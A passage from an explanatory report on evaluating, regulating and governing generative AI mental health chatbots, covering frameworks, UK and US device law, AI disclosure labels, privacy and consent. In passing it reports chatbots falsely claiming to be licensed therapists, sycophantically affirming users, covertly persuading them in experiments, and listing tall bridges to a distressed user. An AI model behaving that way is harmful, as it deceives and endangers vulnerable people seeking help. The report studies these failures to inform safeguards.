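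His reaction supports the rule that a therapist should be present, but one volunteer is too few to show that the four stages make therapy safer. Haber and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Other writers have since applied SAFE-AI well beyond therapy. A policy brief by Refoua and colleagues recommended it as a response to risks such as misinformation, bias and emotional dependence. Seven of SAFE-AI's eight creators co-authored that brief, so it is not an independent endorsement.

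Krome and Guy's Australian handbook of 13 questions, published by Mental Health Chat in 2026, treats digital mental health tools as safety-critical complements to care, according to Balcombe and colleagues. The questions cover the clinician's veto, where an organisation stores its data, whether it audits the tool for fairness between demographic groups, and whether it keeps monitoring the tool after launch. A question such as "who can stop this?" is easy to answer, but the answer doesn't show how the chatbot replies to a suicidal message, so an organisation would still need to test the product.

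### Clinical, relational and operational conditions

Balcombe and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the clinical and organisational requirements. They asked what conditions a generative chatbot must meet to give limited mental health support without increasing psychological or relational harm, and gave a three-part answer.

The proposed clinical requirements are screening for suitability and safe escalation in a crisis. Screening checks whether a chatbot fits a person's needs and goals or whether they need human care. When someone is at risk, the chatbot should stay supportive while it connects them with local services, because a sudden switch to generic warnings can feel like rejection.

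The relational conditions concern what happens between the user and the chatbot over time. The chatbot should keep to a bounded role and not claim to feel, diagnose or provide therapy. When a user proposes something harmful, it should apply what the team calls "anti-collusive friction" by slowing the exchange down and inviting reflection instead of sycophantically agreeing. Somebody must monitor use across many sessions for signs of cumulative harm, such as growing dependence.

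The operational conditions are accountable human oversight, records that an auditor can inspect, independent validation and data sovereignty. Data sovereignty is the collective right of a community, such as an Indigenous people, to govern data about itself. It goes further than privacy, which mainly protects individuals.

Balcombe and colleagues derived these conditions from a narrative review. They searched seven databases, most recently on 8 July 2026, and selected work they considered relevant to their framework. One author screened the sources, and the team did not formally assess the studies' quality. This is a reasonable way to gather ideas from psychiatry, ethics and engineering, but another team might have chosen different sources and reached different conditions. The team separated empirical studies from theoretical writing and acknowledged that the support is uneven. Their claims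 about acute harm are based largely on empirical work, while their explanation of how cumulative harm develops is mostly theoretical.

That theory is psychodynamic, so it looks for the emotional meaning beneath what people say and do. The team uses "algorithmic collusion" to describe a chatbot satisfying the literal request while ignoring the distress behind it. The reply that listed tall bridges would be an example. "Relational hallucination" is their term for a user's belief that the software is really present and cares. Balcombe and colleagues present both ideas as their own hypotheses and state that none of the paper's six concepts is an established diagnosis or a validated measure. To test them, they propose that two people independently code transcripts for signs such as a user's belief that the chatbot has intentions, but they have not yet written the codebook. The concepts would also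 have to reveal something that existing measures of dependence miss.

The paper illustrates the conditions with Eva, a prototype chatbot whose founder is the paper's lead author. Balcombe and colleagues call Eva unvalidated and list nine features for it. The prototype has four of them: a statement of its non-human role, opt-in memory, visual symbols for giving consent, and user-controlled pacing. The other five (suitability screening, reflective friction, crisis escalation, logging of high-risk events, and clinician oversight) exist only as specifications, so the prototype meets neither of the clinical conditions.

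People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and others gave feedback on Eva for more than a year, and Indigenous Australian perspectives also informed the design. This was not a formal study, and the team warns that such a system may seem safer to the people who shaped it than to others.

Balcombe and colleagues use the term "governance-ready", which appears in their paper's title, for a system whose design allows others to evaluate it. They do not claim that such a system is safe or effective, but a hospital that saw the term in a sales brochure might well assume that it is.

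### Where the proposals agree and differ

| Framework | Safety | Privacy | Human oversight | May a chatbot deliver therapy? | Who approves it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READI, Stade and colleagues | Detect danger and escalate | Disclose nothing without authorisation | Expected in the near term | Possibly, if it proves safe and effective | No single body; buyers and users judge the evidence |
| Parks and colleagues | Clear rules for situations of risk | A user priority, but not a separate criterion | Experts and patients check the automated scoring | No, only support and coaching | The company shows its evidence |
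| American Psychological Association | Tested routes to human crisis services | Protective settings by default | People audit samples of conversations | No, it may only supplement care | Independent auditors, for products intended for mental health |
| SAFE-AI, Haber and colleagues | Therapist screens the patient and can intervene | Therapist's account, few personal details | Therapist present throughout | No, it assists the therapist | The therapist, with the patient's consent |
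| Australian handbook | Monitoring after launch | Control over where data is stored | Named clinician | No, it complements care | The named clinician has a veto |
| Balcombe and colleagues | Screening and crisis escalation | Consent, plus community control of data | Accountable people review the system | No, only bounded support | Independent validators |

All six call for safety measures, protection of what users disclose and some human involvement, but they differ greatly in how much work human oversight requires. A therapist using SAFE-AI follows every exchange, whereas the auditors in the American Psychological Association's advisory would read a sample afterwards. Only auditing a sample could work for a product with millions of users, and it would find most failures too late to help the person affected.

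The disagreement over whether AI should provide therapy is partly about evidence. Stade and colleagues distinguish AI that assists a clinician, AI whose suggestions a clinician reviews, and AI that treats people without a clinician. They expect the first two kinds to dominate for now and leave open whether people will ever want fully autonomous treatment or consider it safe enough. Good trials could change their position, but would be less likely to change that of NCPS, which regards therapy as a human process that software should not try to replace. Parks and colleagues avoid the question by calling what a chatbot does coaching, although a user who regularly follows its advice on panic attacks may not distinguish this from therapy.

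Who approves a system also determines what gets checked. Auditors can inspect a product without meeting its users, therapists usually can't examine the model their patients use, and people using ChatGPT alone at home have no therapist to ask. Balcombe and colleagues come closest to combining the two kinds of check, as they require both screening users and validating the system. They also want specialised products to meet higher standards than general-purpose ones, but argue that regulators should consider what a system does as well as how it is marketed. These positions could conflict when a general-purpose chatbot provides counselling.

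### The objection that frameworks multiply untested

In *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, Golden and Aboujaoude compare and criticize seven frameworks, including READI and their own FAITA-MH. The seven overlap heavily on safety, but none reports that people with lived experience helped design its criteria. None includes a system for tracking harmful events after release or a procedure for its own revision.

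These frameworks had been tried out only by their developers, if at all. Two of the teams used their own chatbots. In the MHealth-EVAL trial, one of these two, evaluators role-played common mental health situations with the chatbot Psyfy and rated its replies. The raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but they included people who had conducted the conversations. READI had no validation study, and nobody had published figures on whether different raters give the same FAITA-MH scores.

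With so many frameworks, a company can choose the one its product is most likely to satisfy, and a health service cannot easily compare two chatbots that passed different tests. More seriously, the comparison of frameworks includes no study showing that chatbots with better scores do less harm, so even a well-organised framework could measure the wrong things.

Several groups have proposed requirements for safety, privacy and oversight, which shows a useful consensus among specialists. Their agreement would be stronger evidence that the requirements are sound if the groups had worked more independently. Some contributors overlap. Golden sat on the American Psychological Association's panel, as did Caroline Figueroa, who spoke at the Delft workshop. Many of the frameworks also start from the same literature. CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development*, which describes how a US health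 AI coalition is building its own testing framework, uses a narrative literature review as well.

It might also help if researchers stopped adding frameworks. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* deliberately maps the components of its chatbot design, MIND-SAFE, to FAITA-MH and READI instead of proposing a new evaluation scheme. This keeps the vocabulary consistent, but a mapping shows only that the designers considered each criterion and gives little evidence of how the chatbot performs.

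Golden and Aboujaoude propose a "living meta-framework", a shared set of criteria that an international consortium would keep up to date. Every mental health chatbot would meet basic requirements on transparency, privacy, crisis referral and marketing claims, and riskier functions would require more evidence. Because companies often update their models without notice, a public registry would record which version of a chatbot had passed which version of the criteria. To limit industry influence, companies would pay into a common fund with a cap, and funders could not evaluate their own or competing products.

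This would make results easier to compare, and pooled reports of harm could eventually show whether the criteria predict harm. But it is still a proposal, and it would need money and cooperation from organisations that have so far preferred to write their own rules. The early steps are small enough to happen soon: an interim working group under an established international body, then a published table showing how the existing frameworks' criteria correspond. The consortium would also include people with lived experience, whom some groups have already begun to involve. The Society for Digital Mental Health's *Responsible Integration of Generative AI and Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) brought patient organisations together with clinicians and developers. The first phase of that work identified common beliefs and misconceptions about AI rather than criteria for a product.

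*Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a scoping review of earlier reviews, argues that more exhortation will not help and calls for enforceable standards with measurable outcomes. It proposes a minimum standard covering six areas: validation, safety, equity, economic value, adoption and accountability. For example, a model that screens people for illness or predicts relapse would have to perform consistently across groups from different places and periods before it was used in care. This is the most direct response to the concern that exhortation is not enough, because a product can fail such a test. A product can also fail test suites such as VERA-MH, which score chatbots' responses in simulated conversations.

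## Setting the system's boundaries: purpose, users and role

Whether a reply passes a test depends partly on what the chatbot is for. Declining to discuss childhood trauma may be appropriate for a sleep coach but may fail the user of a therapy chatbot. The maker therefore has to state and enforce a system boundary, which defines what the system does, for whom, and when it hands over to a person. A product's intended purpose also largely determines whether medical device law applies to it.

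### How a maker sets a boundary

The maker begins by stating the product's intended purpose. *Digital Mental Health Technology*, the 2025 guidance from the UK regulator MHRA, includes a form on which makers describe the clinical problem, their claims for the product, the symptom or condition it targets, and when in a course of care people would use it. "Helps adults with mild depression practise therapy exercises between appointments" would cover most of these points, but "Supports your mental health" is too vague to test a product against.

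Next, the maker names the users. The user may not be the patient, as when a parent uses an app to help an anxious child. The form also has an entry for contra-indications, meaning people or settings for which the product is unsuitable. A lack of evidence is reason enough to list a group, so a maker whose trial left out people with psychosis could list them.

The maker also has to choose the chatbot's role. A chatbot that gives information might explain what a panic attack is. A coach helps someone practise a skill, such as slow breathing, and a therapist assesses a problem and treats it. The evidence and safeguards a chatbot needs depend on its role, and an LLM can slip from one role to another within a few messages.

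Finally, the maker decides when the system should stop. A risk of suicide is the obvious trigger, but a chatbot might also hand over when symptoms get worse, a request falls outside its role, or a planned course of exercises ends. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed reminders that a therapy device is for a particular condition and a set period. They also wanted patients and clinicians to agree in advance on what to do if symptoms got worse, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

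### Instructions and screening

A stated role has no effect on a conversation until the maker builds it into the product. One way is to write it into the model's prompt, the text the model receives along with the user's messages. In *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, the computer scientists Sorio Boit and Rajvardhan Patil recommend that the prompt specify the therapeutic approach, the tone and reading level, and constraints such as not giving unverified medical information. For a sleep coach, the maker might write that the chatbot teaches sleep habits in plain language, never discusses doses of medicine, and refers anyone with severe symptoms to a doctor.

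Prompts guide a trained model without changing its internal parameters, so the instruction makes the sleep coach less likely to give advice on medicines but cannot rule it out. Boit and Patil's design, MIND-SAFE, therefore surrounds the prompt with other layers. Software checks each incoming message for signs of risk. The chatbot then draws on stored information about the user and on material from established therapies, and an ethical filter checks its reply. Therapists oversee improvements to the system over time. If a user did get the model to suggest a dose, the filter could catch it.

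MIND-SAFE is a conceptual framework that Boit and Patil have not yet tested. They propose comparing it with a baseline model to see whether the extra layers help. The design is a reasonable account of where to put the limits, but there are no figures yet on how often a system stays within them.

Screening controls who gets access. FDA's advisers wanted a clinician to evaluate each patient before prescribing a therapy chatbot, partly to find medical causes of the symptoms, such as substance use or a metabolic condition. People who download a product themselves don't get this evaluation. The maker can ask about symptoms and diagnoses, but users can change their answers to get access.

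In the UK, screening can also affect a product's legal status. The MHRA lists screening and triage among the clinical tasks that can help make software a medical device. It also treats a standard depression questionnaire as a sign of clinical purpose if people can keep using the product whatever they score. The maker of a well-being chatbot therefore has a legal reason to turn away high scorers. Doing so would keep the product within its stated purpose but exclude the people most in need of help, so the maker would have to direct them to suitable help elsewhere.

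### When a chatbot is a medical device in the UK

The MHRA applies two tests, and software that passes both is likely to be a medical device. The first is whether the product has a medical purpose, which means that it performs a clinical task, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or preventing, and targets a condition or symptoms at a level that a clinician could diagnose or would consider relevant. An app that tracks anxiety levels meets both parts of this test, while one that tracks mental performance in sport meets only the first because it doesn't target a clinical condition.

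Small changes in wording can give a product a medical purpose. In the MHRA's view, a product that is only for poor sleep below the clinical level has no medical purpose, but it gains one if the maker extends it to insomnia disorder or claims that better sleep can prevent depression. A product that "reduces stress for those with epilepsy" also has a medical purpose, because its users have a diagnosed condition.

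The second test concerns functionality, or what the software does with information. Software has low functionality if it only stores information, passes it on unchanged, displays fixed content or makes a calculation that users can easily check. Personalised replies and AI processing count as high functionality. A fixed sign-in form for entering personal details is therefore low, but a generative AI chatbot that collects those details along with symptoms is high. MHRA also puts an "AI coach / companion / therapist" in the high category. For an LLM chatbot, the outcome therefore usually depends on medical purpose alone.

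A maker cannot use a disclaimer to settle whether its product has a medical purpose. MHRA looks at labels, instructions, websites, social media and adverts, and says it can help to check what typical users understand and how they use the product. In one of its examples, a company describes a well-being product on its website, but it suggests on social media that the product lowers the risk of depression, or family doctors regularly recommend it for moderate depression. The company must either comply with medical device law or remove the suggestions and make sure that nobody uses the product for a medical purpose.

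Once software counts as a medical device, its risk class determines who checks it. In Great Britain, a chatbot that treats people without diagnosing them would generally be in class I, the lowest, so its maker self-certifies it and registers it with the MHRA. A product that provides a diagnosis, or decisive information for one, is in class IIa and needs approval from an outside body. A product that the public use directly may be in class IIa even if it gives only an indicative diagnosis.

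Northern Ireland follows newer European Union rules, which put almost all mental health software devices in class IIa or above. Many app stores treat the UK as a single market, so a maker that sells through them has to satisfy both sets of rules. A company that didn't have to meet the EU rules could sell a therapy chatbot in Great Britain without approval from any outside body. The classification may change because the government is still drafting new device rules. The MHRA's work on proportionate regulation of these products will continue until autumn 2028, according to the project page, also titled *Digital Mental Health Technology*.

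### Wellness products and devices in the United States

Under US law, a product's status also depends on its maker's intention. It is a device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion and which other low-risk products it does not intend to regulate.

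FDA's policy on wellness products allows makers to claim that a product helps with relaxation, stress, sleep or self-esteem. They can mention a disease only if they say that healthy choices "may help living well with" it or may help reduce the risk of it, and if medical opinion generally accepts the link. One of FDA's examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety. The policy does not cover a claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder".

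The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that the two kinds of wellness claim have different legal consequences. Low-risk software that makes no disease claim is not a device. Software that mentions a disease in the permitted way comes under enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA chooses not to enforce requirements that might apply. Neither status shows that a product is safe or effective.

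A wellness product must also be low risk. The FDA's test excludes invasive or implanted products and any technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. Its examples of products that fail are physical, such as lasers, sunlamps and implants. It includes no example of a chatbot, so it is unclear when a conversation would count as a risk.

FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a dispute over whether wellness products can be kept separate from medical use. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the consumer app Ash, argued that generative AI wellness products can remain low risk under existing policy. Asked how the company separates the two uses, Hull pointed to repeated notices that Ash cannot diagnose and that users must combine it with professional care. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health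 Research, replied in effect that the categories overlap, since a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Hull's company benefits from a wide wellness category, but neither speaker offered data on how often users move from wellness to medical use.

### The advisory committee of November 2025 and what followed

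The committee met online on 6 November 2025 to advise FDA on generative AI devices for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available AI tools, which include most of the chatbots that people use for support. FDA asked about a hypothetical prescription product, an LLM that gives therapy at home to adults with major depression who are not seeing a therapist.

Members thought such a product could widen access and shorten waiting times. They also worried about missed signs of danger, false information, bias and overuse, and wanted to keep the product's function from drifting from its intended use. They asked that the label give the product's purpose, the limits of its use and who may prescribe it, and clearly state that the user is talking to AI.

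FDA then asked how the risks would change if the maker broadened the product's intended use. Members judged every version sold without a prescription to be significantly riskier. For people who already had a diagnosis, they would consider such a product only if the depression was mild and there was a reliable way to verify the diagnosis. They thought a product that also diagnosed depression would be more dangerous, because current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidality. A product that diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness seemed riskiest. Members were also strongly uncomfortable with non-prescription or autonomous use by anyone aged 21 or under. These were expert judgements about a hypothetical product, but they show how much the risk depends on a system's users and role, even when the underlying model stays the same.

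Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, whose team built Therabot, opposed rigid rules that tie products to one diagnosis or require a prescription. Many patients have more than one condition, and a chatbot that could discuss only depression might fail someone who also has panic attacks.

FDA had authorised no generative AI device for a mental health condition as of 29 September 2026, according to Moen (2026) in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page from an app company. FDA plans to issue guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments but has given no publication date. Moen also writes that nothing public followed the committee's meeting, but the agency took a broader step in August.

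On 18 August, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), a discussion paper on generative AI devices across medicine. The agency describes the paper as a way to gather early views. It does not change policy and is not draft guidance, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the paper proposes judging risk on two scales. The first covers what the AI does, and rises from giving non-directive information to directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally acting autonomously. The second covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A chatbot that explained panic attacks would be near the bottom of the first scale. One that treated depression without a clinician's supervision would be at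 the top of both, since missing a suicide risk could lead to a death. This would tie oversight more closely to a chatbot's role, but only for products that already count as devices. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with competing advice on how to proceed.

### One chatbot under four descriptions

Suppose a company sells an LLM chatbot that talks users through a stressful day and teaches breathing exercises. The company changes the chatbot's description three times but changes the software only the third time, when it adds an assessment.

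| Description | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps you relax" | Not a device, unless other material or actual use implies a clinical purpose | Not a device, if low risk |
| "Teaches relaxation skills which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety" | Probably a class I device | Probably a wellness product under enforcement discretion, if low risk |
| "Treats anxiety" | Class I device; the company certifies it and registers it with MHRA | Device; FDA would normally review it before sale |
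| "Tells you whether you have an anxiety disorder and treats it" | Class IIa device; an outside body must approve it | Device, with a heavier burden of proof |

In the second description, the FDA accepts the cautious phrase "may help living well with", but the MHRA would probably interpret it as offering support to people with a clinical condition. A company could therefore use the same sentence in both markets and have a regulated product only in the UK.

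In Britain, a company that claims its product "treats anxiety" must comply with medical device law, including requirements for risk assessment and monitoring after sale. In the United States, existing rules for digital therapies without AI require software validation, hazard analysis, suitable labelling and well-controlled clinical trials. A new kind of AI therapy might need De Novo review, the FDA's route for devices with no equivalent already on the market.

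A user with panic attacks would receive the same replies under all three descriptions. The new wording might attract more people with serious anxiety, which is a good reason for closer checks. But the original product was not necessarily safe for the anxious people already using it.

### Where boundaries break

The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can state that its product does not provide therapy, but a user can ignore that and describe a panic attack to it. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's advisers about a grey area of products that companies market for one purpose but people use as mental health tools. The researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong added that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, which contradicts any disclaimer.

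The MHRA's attention to real-world use does not clearly solve this problem. Read literally, its instruction to stop medical use or comply with device law would put a heavy burden on OpenAI, but the guidance concerns products that support mental health and well-being, and its examples do not include a general-purpose chatbot. It also does not specify how much unplanned use would change a product's intended purpose. A doctor's regular recommendation is easier to identify as evidence of such use than millions of private decisions to ask ChatGPT about feeling low.

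Purpose-built chatbots have a different weakness in that users can steer a conversation beyond the stated role. Someone might ask a sleep coach about waking at four in the morning, then about the worries that cause it, then about a marriage, and finally about whether to stop taking an antidepressant. Each question follows naturally from the last, and the model draws on the whole conversation as well as its instructions. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, which suggests that a limit that works in the first few messages may fail later.

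Reminding users of the chatbot's role is the easiest response, but Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems. Regulators might need to limit what these systems may do. For the sleep coach, that could mean blocking replies about changing medication, even when the user insists. This would protect users from bad advice, but it could also prevent the chatbot from warning them plainly not to stop their medication suddenly. The maker would need to allow that warning and a referral to the prescriber.

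### All generative AI, or only products with health claims?

WHO's January 2026 workshop wanted all generative AI to be covered. The argument for this is that many people seek help from products that make no health claims, so rules limited to products with such claims would miss most conversations about mental health. Narrow rules would also discourage companies from making health claims. A company that tested its chatbot and announced that it treats anxiety would face a review, while a rival with far more anxious users could avoid one by making no claim.

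The opposing view is that regulators can work only with a defined use. To judge a depression treatment, they need to know who will use it, what it should achieve and what to compare it with. A general-purpose chatbot has countless uses, and its maker may update it many times a year. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, told Fox News in January 2026 that for tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT, "we're not going to outrun that lion", though he still wanted the agency to guard against major safety concerns (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-scale approach to risk but insists that "device" should not include software outside the legal definition.

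The objection is a convincing argument against sending every chatbot through device review. Zuckerman, who wants stricter rules, doubted that an understaffed FDA could monitor even mental health devices that keep changing. But the proportionate response the workshop called for could apply device law to products that make health claims and place lighter duties, such as testing replies to suicidal users, on any chatbot that many people use for support. Legislatures could impose these duties, and some US states have gone further by forbidding AI therapy.

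These lighter duties would need a trigger other than the maker's own claims. The number of people who use a product for emotional support is one candidate, but counting them requires conversations that the companies hold. A regulator would need reliable figures from the companies and a definition of emotional support narrow enough to apply consistently.

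## Transparency about governance, privacy and consent

Regulators depend on companies for figures on who uses general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and the users often know little about the product. Most frameworks call for "transparency", but the word covers three kinds of disclosure. A company can tell users that they are talking to a machine and what the machine cannot do. It can tell them what happens to the conversation, including who stores it, who reads it and who else can obtain it. It can also tell the public how the system is governed, including who approved it, who can stop it, how the company tested it and what has gone wrong. A company may do one of these well and neglect the rest; for example, it could tell users at the start of every session that they are talking to an AI and still pass their answers to advertisers.

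### Telling users that they are talking to AI

*Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* describes a chatbot with "Therapist" and "Psychologist" in its name that did not disclose that it was AI in its description or its first few messages. None of the chatbots in that evaluation claimed to provide therapy. Two had CBT (cognitive behavioural therapy) in their titles, but the evaluators saw no sign of its principles in the conversations.

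Experiments suggest that a plain AI label has little effect on a chatbot's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups. One group saw no banner, and another read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third group read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

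The plain label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and made them slightly less likely to want to use it again. But the warnings did not reliably change how right people thought they had been, or whether they intended to make amends. People also felt just as understood and cared for, and that feeling may be how flattery persuades. The study does not quite rule out a small benefit, because the margins of error for people's belief that they were right extended to about 0.2 standard deviations, beyond the 0.15 the team had set as the smallest effect of interest.

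In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they had read its purpose and instructions. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy while hiding its aim to persuade. Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, but only 6.3 points when people also read the chatbot's purpose and instructions. The label probably failed to reduce influence because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they had talked to AI. European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to AI since August 2026.

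Neither team studied people seeking help for distress, and each participant had only one conversation. A mental health app's nearest equivalent to the disclosure that worked might be "we designed this chatbot to keep you talking", or a statement that the company earns more when people subscribe, but neither team tested such a statement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect could fade as people get used to the notice, and that it depends on the company telling the truth.

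Labelling a chatbot as AI can reduce the comfort people get from it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises a study in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but this advantage disappeared when people believed the reply came from AI. When both kinds of reply were labelled accurately, people felt equally heard. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes another experiment, in which AI wrote every reply and people rated those labelled as human more empathetic. According to *CompanionSim* (2026), a chatbot's statements that it is AI also lowered ratings of its likability and of people's cognitive trust in it. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to make the label less noticeable.

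Repeatedly reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot is more controversial. Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They want researchers to find out which wording works and how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). Their paper includes no experiment, but their argument is a good reason to test reminders before making them compulsory.

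People may confide more when they know that the listener is a machine. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* cites studies in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose personal information. Other research suggests that distrust of AI may outweigh this effect in health care. If the first studies are right, telling users that they are talking to a machine could increase the amount of private information a company holds.

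### Why a chat is not confidential

A conversation with a chatbot can reveal far more than a search for "panic attack", including when the attacks began, what the person was hiding from a partner and whether they had thought of suicide. Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* that people undervalue such disclosures compared with tangible assets, and that a chatbot's sympathetic tone encourages them to be candid. A company may also combine months of conversation with data from a watch or a shopping account. The resulting profile can be detailed enough to identify someone without a name.

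Users may assume that the law protects what they tell a chatbot. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey of 846 adults in China, in which many people disclosed personal information to a health chatbot despite privacy concerns. Some did so because they believed, at times wrongly, that the information would stay confidential. In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, generally binds only certain health organisations and the businesses that handle data for them, so many consumer chatbots fall outside it.

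Courts can obtain chat records too. On 10 February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents that a defendant, Bradley Heppner, had prepared using the consumer version of the chatbot Claude for legal research. His written opinion followed on 17 February, according to Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026). Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy gave Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, according to Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026). The FBI had seized from Heppner's home about 31 documents recording the conversations, so deleting the chats from the company's servers would not have kept them private.

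The case was about legal advice, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning could still matter for mental health. Rakoff quoted scholarship stating that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional who is subject to discipline, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era*. American law has a separate privilege for conversations with a psychotherapist, but on this reasoning a chatbot user could not claim it. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found 12 legal cases in which chat histories had already played a part. Civil opponents, as well as the police, can seek the records, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), so an angry message about a former partner could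 come up in a custody dispute.

Users' data may also reach advertisers. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, charged the online counselling service BetterHelp with disclosing users' email addresses, IP addresses and answers to health questionnaires to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest, after promising to keep such data private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, and the final order prohibits it from sharing health data for advertising. It was the first time the FTC had returned money to consumers whose health data a company had compromised. Although BetterHelp is not a chatbot, the case was about broken privacy promises, and a chatbot company could break its promises in the same way.

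Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, even if it keeps its promises about how it uses that data. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. The authority had begun investigating after press reports and blocked the app in February 2023. Until then, Luka had identified no legal basis for its use of data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no way to check users' ages, although it had declared that minors could not use Replika, according to the EDPB's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*. The age checks that Luka later introduced still had shortcomings, so the authority also ordered it to comply. The authority left to separate proceedings whether Luka has a legal basis for processing data throughout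 the life of the AI system, which could include training.

### A model for governing health chatbots

Liu and Liu's model covers chatbots that hold sustained conversations with consumers about their health, including mental health check-ins. It divides duties among developers, the companies that deploy the product, health institutions, regulators and users. Certification would depend on what a system can do, so a "wellness" app that gave advice on medication would face the checks for medication advice. Companies that sell directly to the public would owe users a heightened duty of care. Independent certification could lower the cost of meeting that duty but could not remove it.

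The model covers data in the most detail. Software sorts each message by sensitivity, and the category determines the rules for consent, storage and sharing.

| Content | Consent | Storage | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health question | Agreement at sign-up | Limited period, adjustable by the user | Anonymised research, with an opt-out |
| Mental health disclosure without a crisis | Short separate request | No routine storage if the user declines, only a brief safety copy | No commercial use |
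| Crisis | No request before help | Only for safety audits, legal review or legal compliance | Emergency action that the law allows or requires |
| Personal history built up over time | Explicit permission, renewed periodically | Automatic deletion unless the user renews | Separate permission for each purpose |

Someone who asked how much sleep adults need would not be asked for any new permission. If the same person then mentioned crying every night since a divorce, the chatbot would ask permission to keep that part of the conversation, and would carry on talking if the person refused. These protections depend on the software classifying messages correctly. If it misclassified the remark about the divorce as a general question, the company could store it under the weaker rules.

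Deletion also has a technical limit. A company can erase its logs, user profiles and summaries, but engineers have no reliable way to remove what a model learned from a conversation during training and prove that it is gone. Liu and Liu want companies to explain this and to leave sensitive conversations out of training unless the user explicitly agrees. This seems the right default, because a user who later changes their mind can't reliably have the conversation's effect on the model removed.

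Liu and Liu acknowledge that many parts of the model are untested. The model also does not readily extend to general-purpose chatbots. To find health disclosures in ChatGPT, a company might have to scan every conversation, including those about cooking and computer code. Liu and Liu leave that problem for separate analysis.

### Consent in distress and from minors

Consent is valid only if a person understands what will happen, agrees to a particular use and can refuse without losing something they need. In the middle of a panic attack, few people will read a privacy policy, and many will press "accept" just to reach the chatbot. Liu and Liu propose asking as little as possible at that moment. The chatbot would give a short explanation in plain language with a few standard choices. If the user ignored it, the company would keep no routine record, and the user could decide later, when calmer.

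They also propose judging a consent screen by whether people understand it, feel confident in their decision and do not find it a burden. The proportion who press "accept" is a poor measure because a confusing screen with one large button could still get a high acceptance rate. Testing should include people in emotional distress, who are the most likely to have trouble with the screen.

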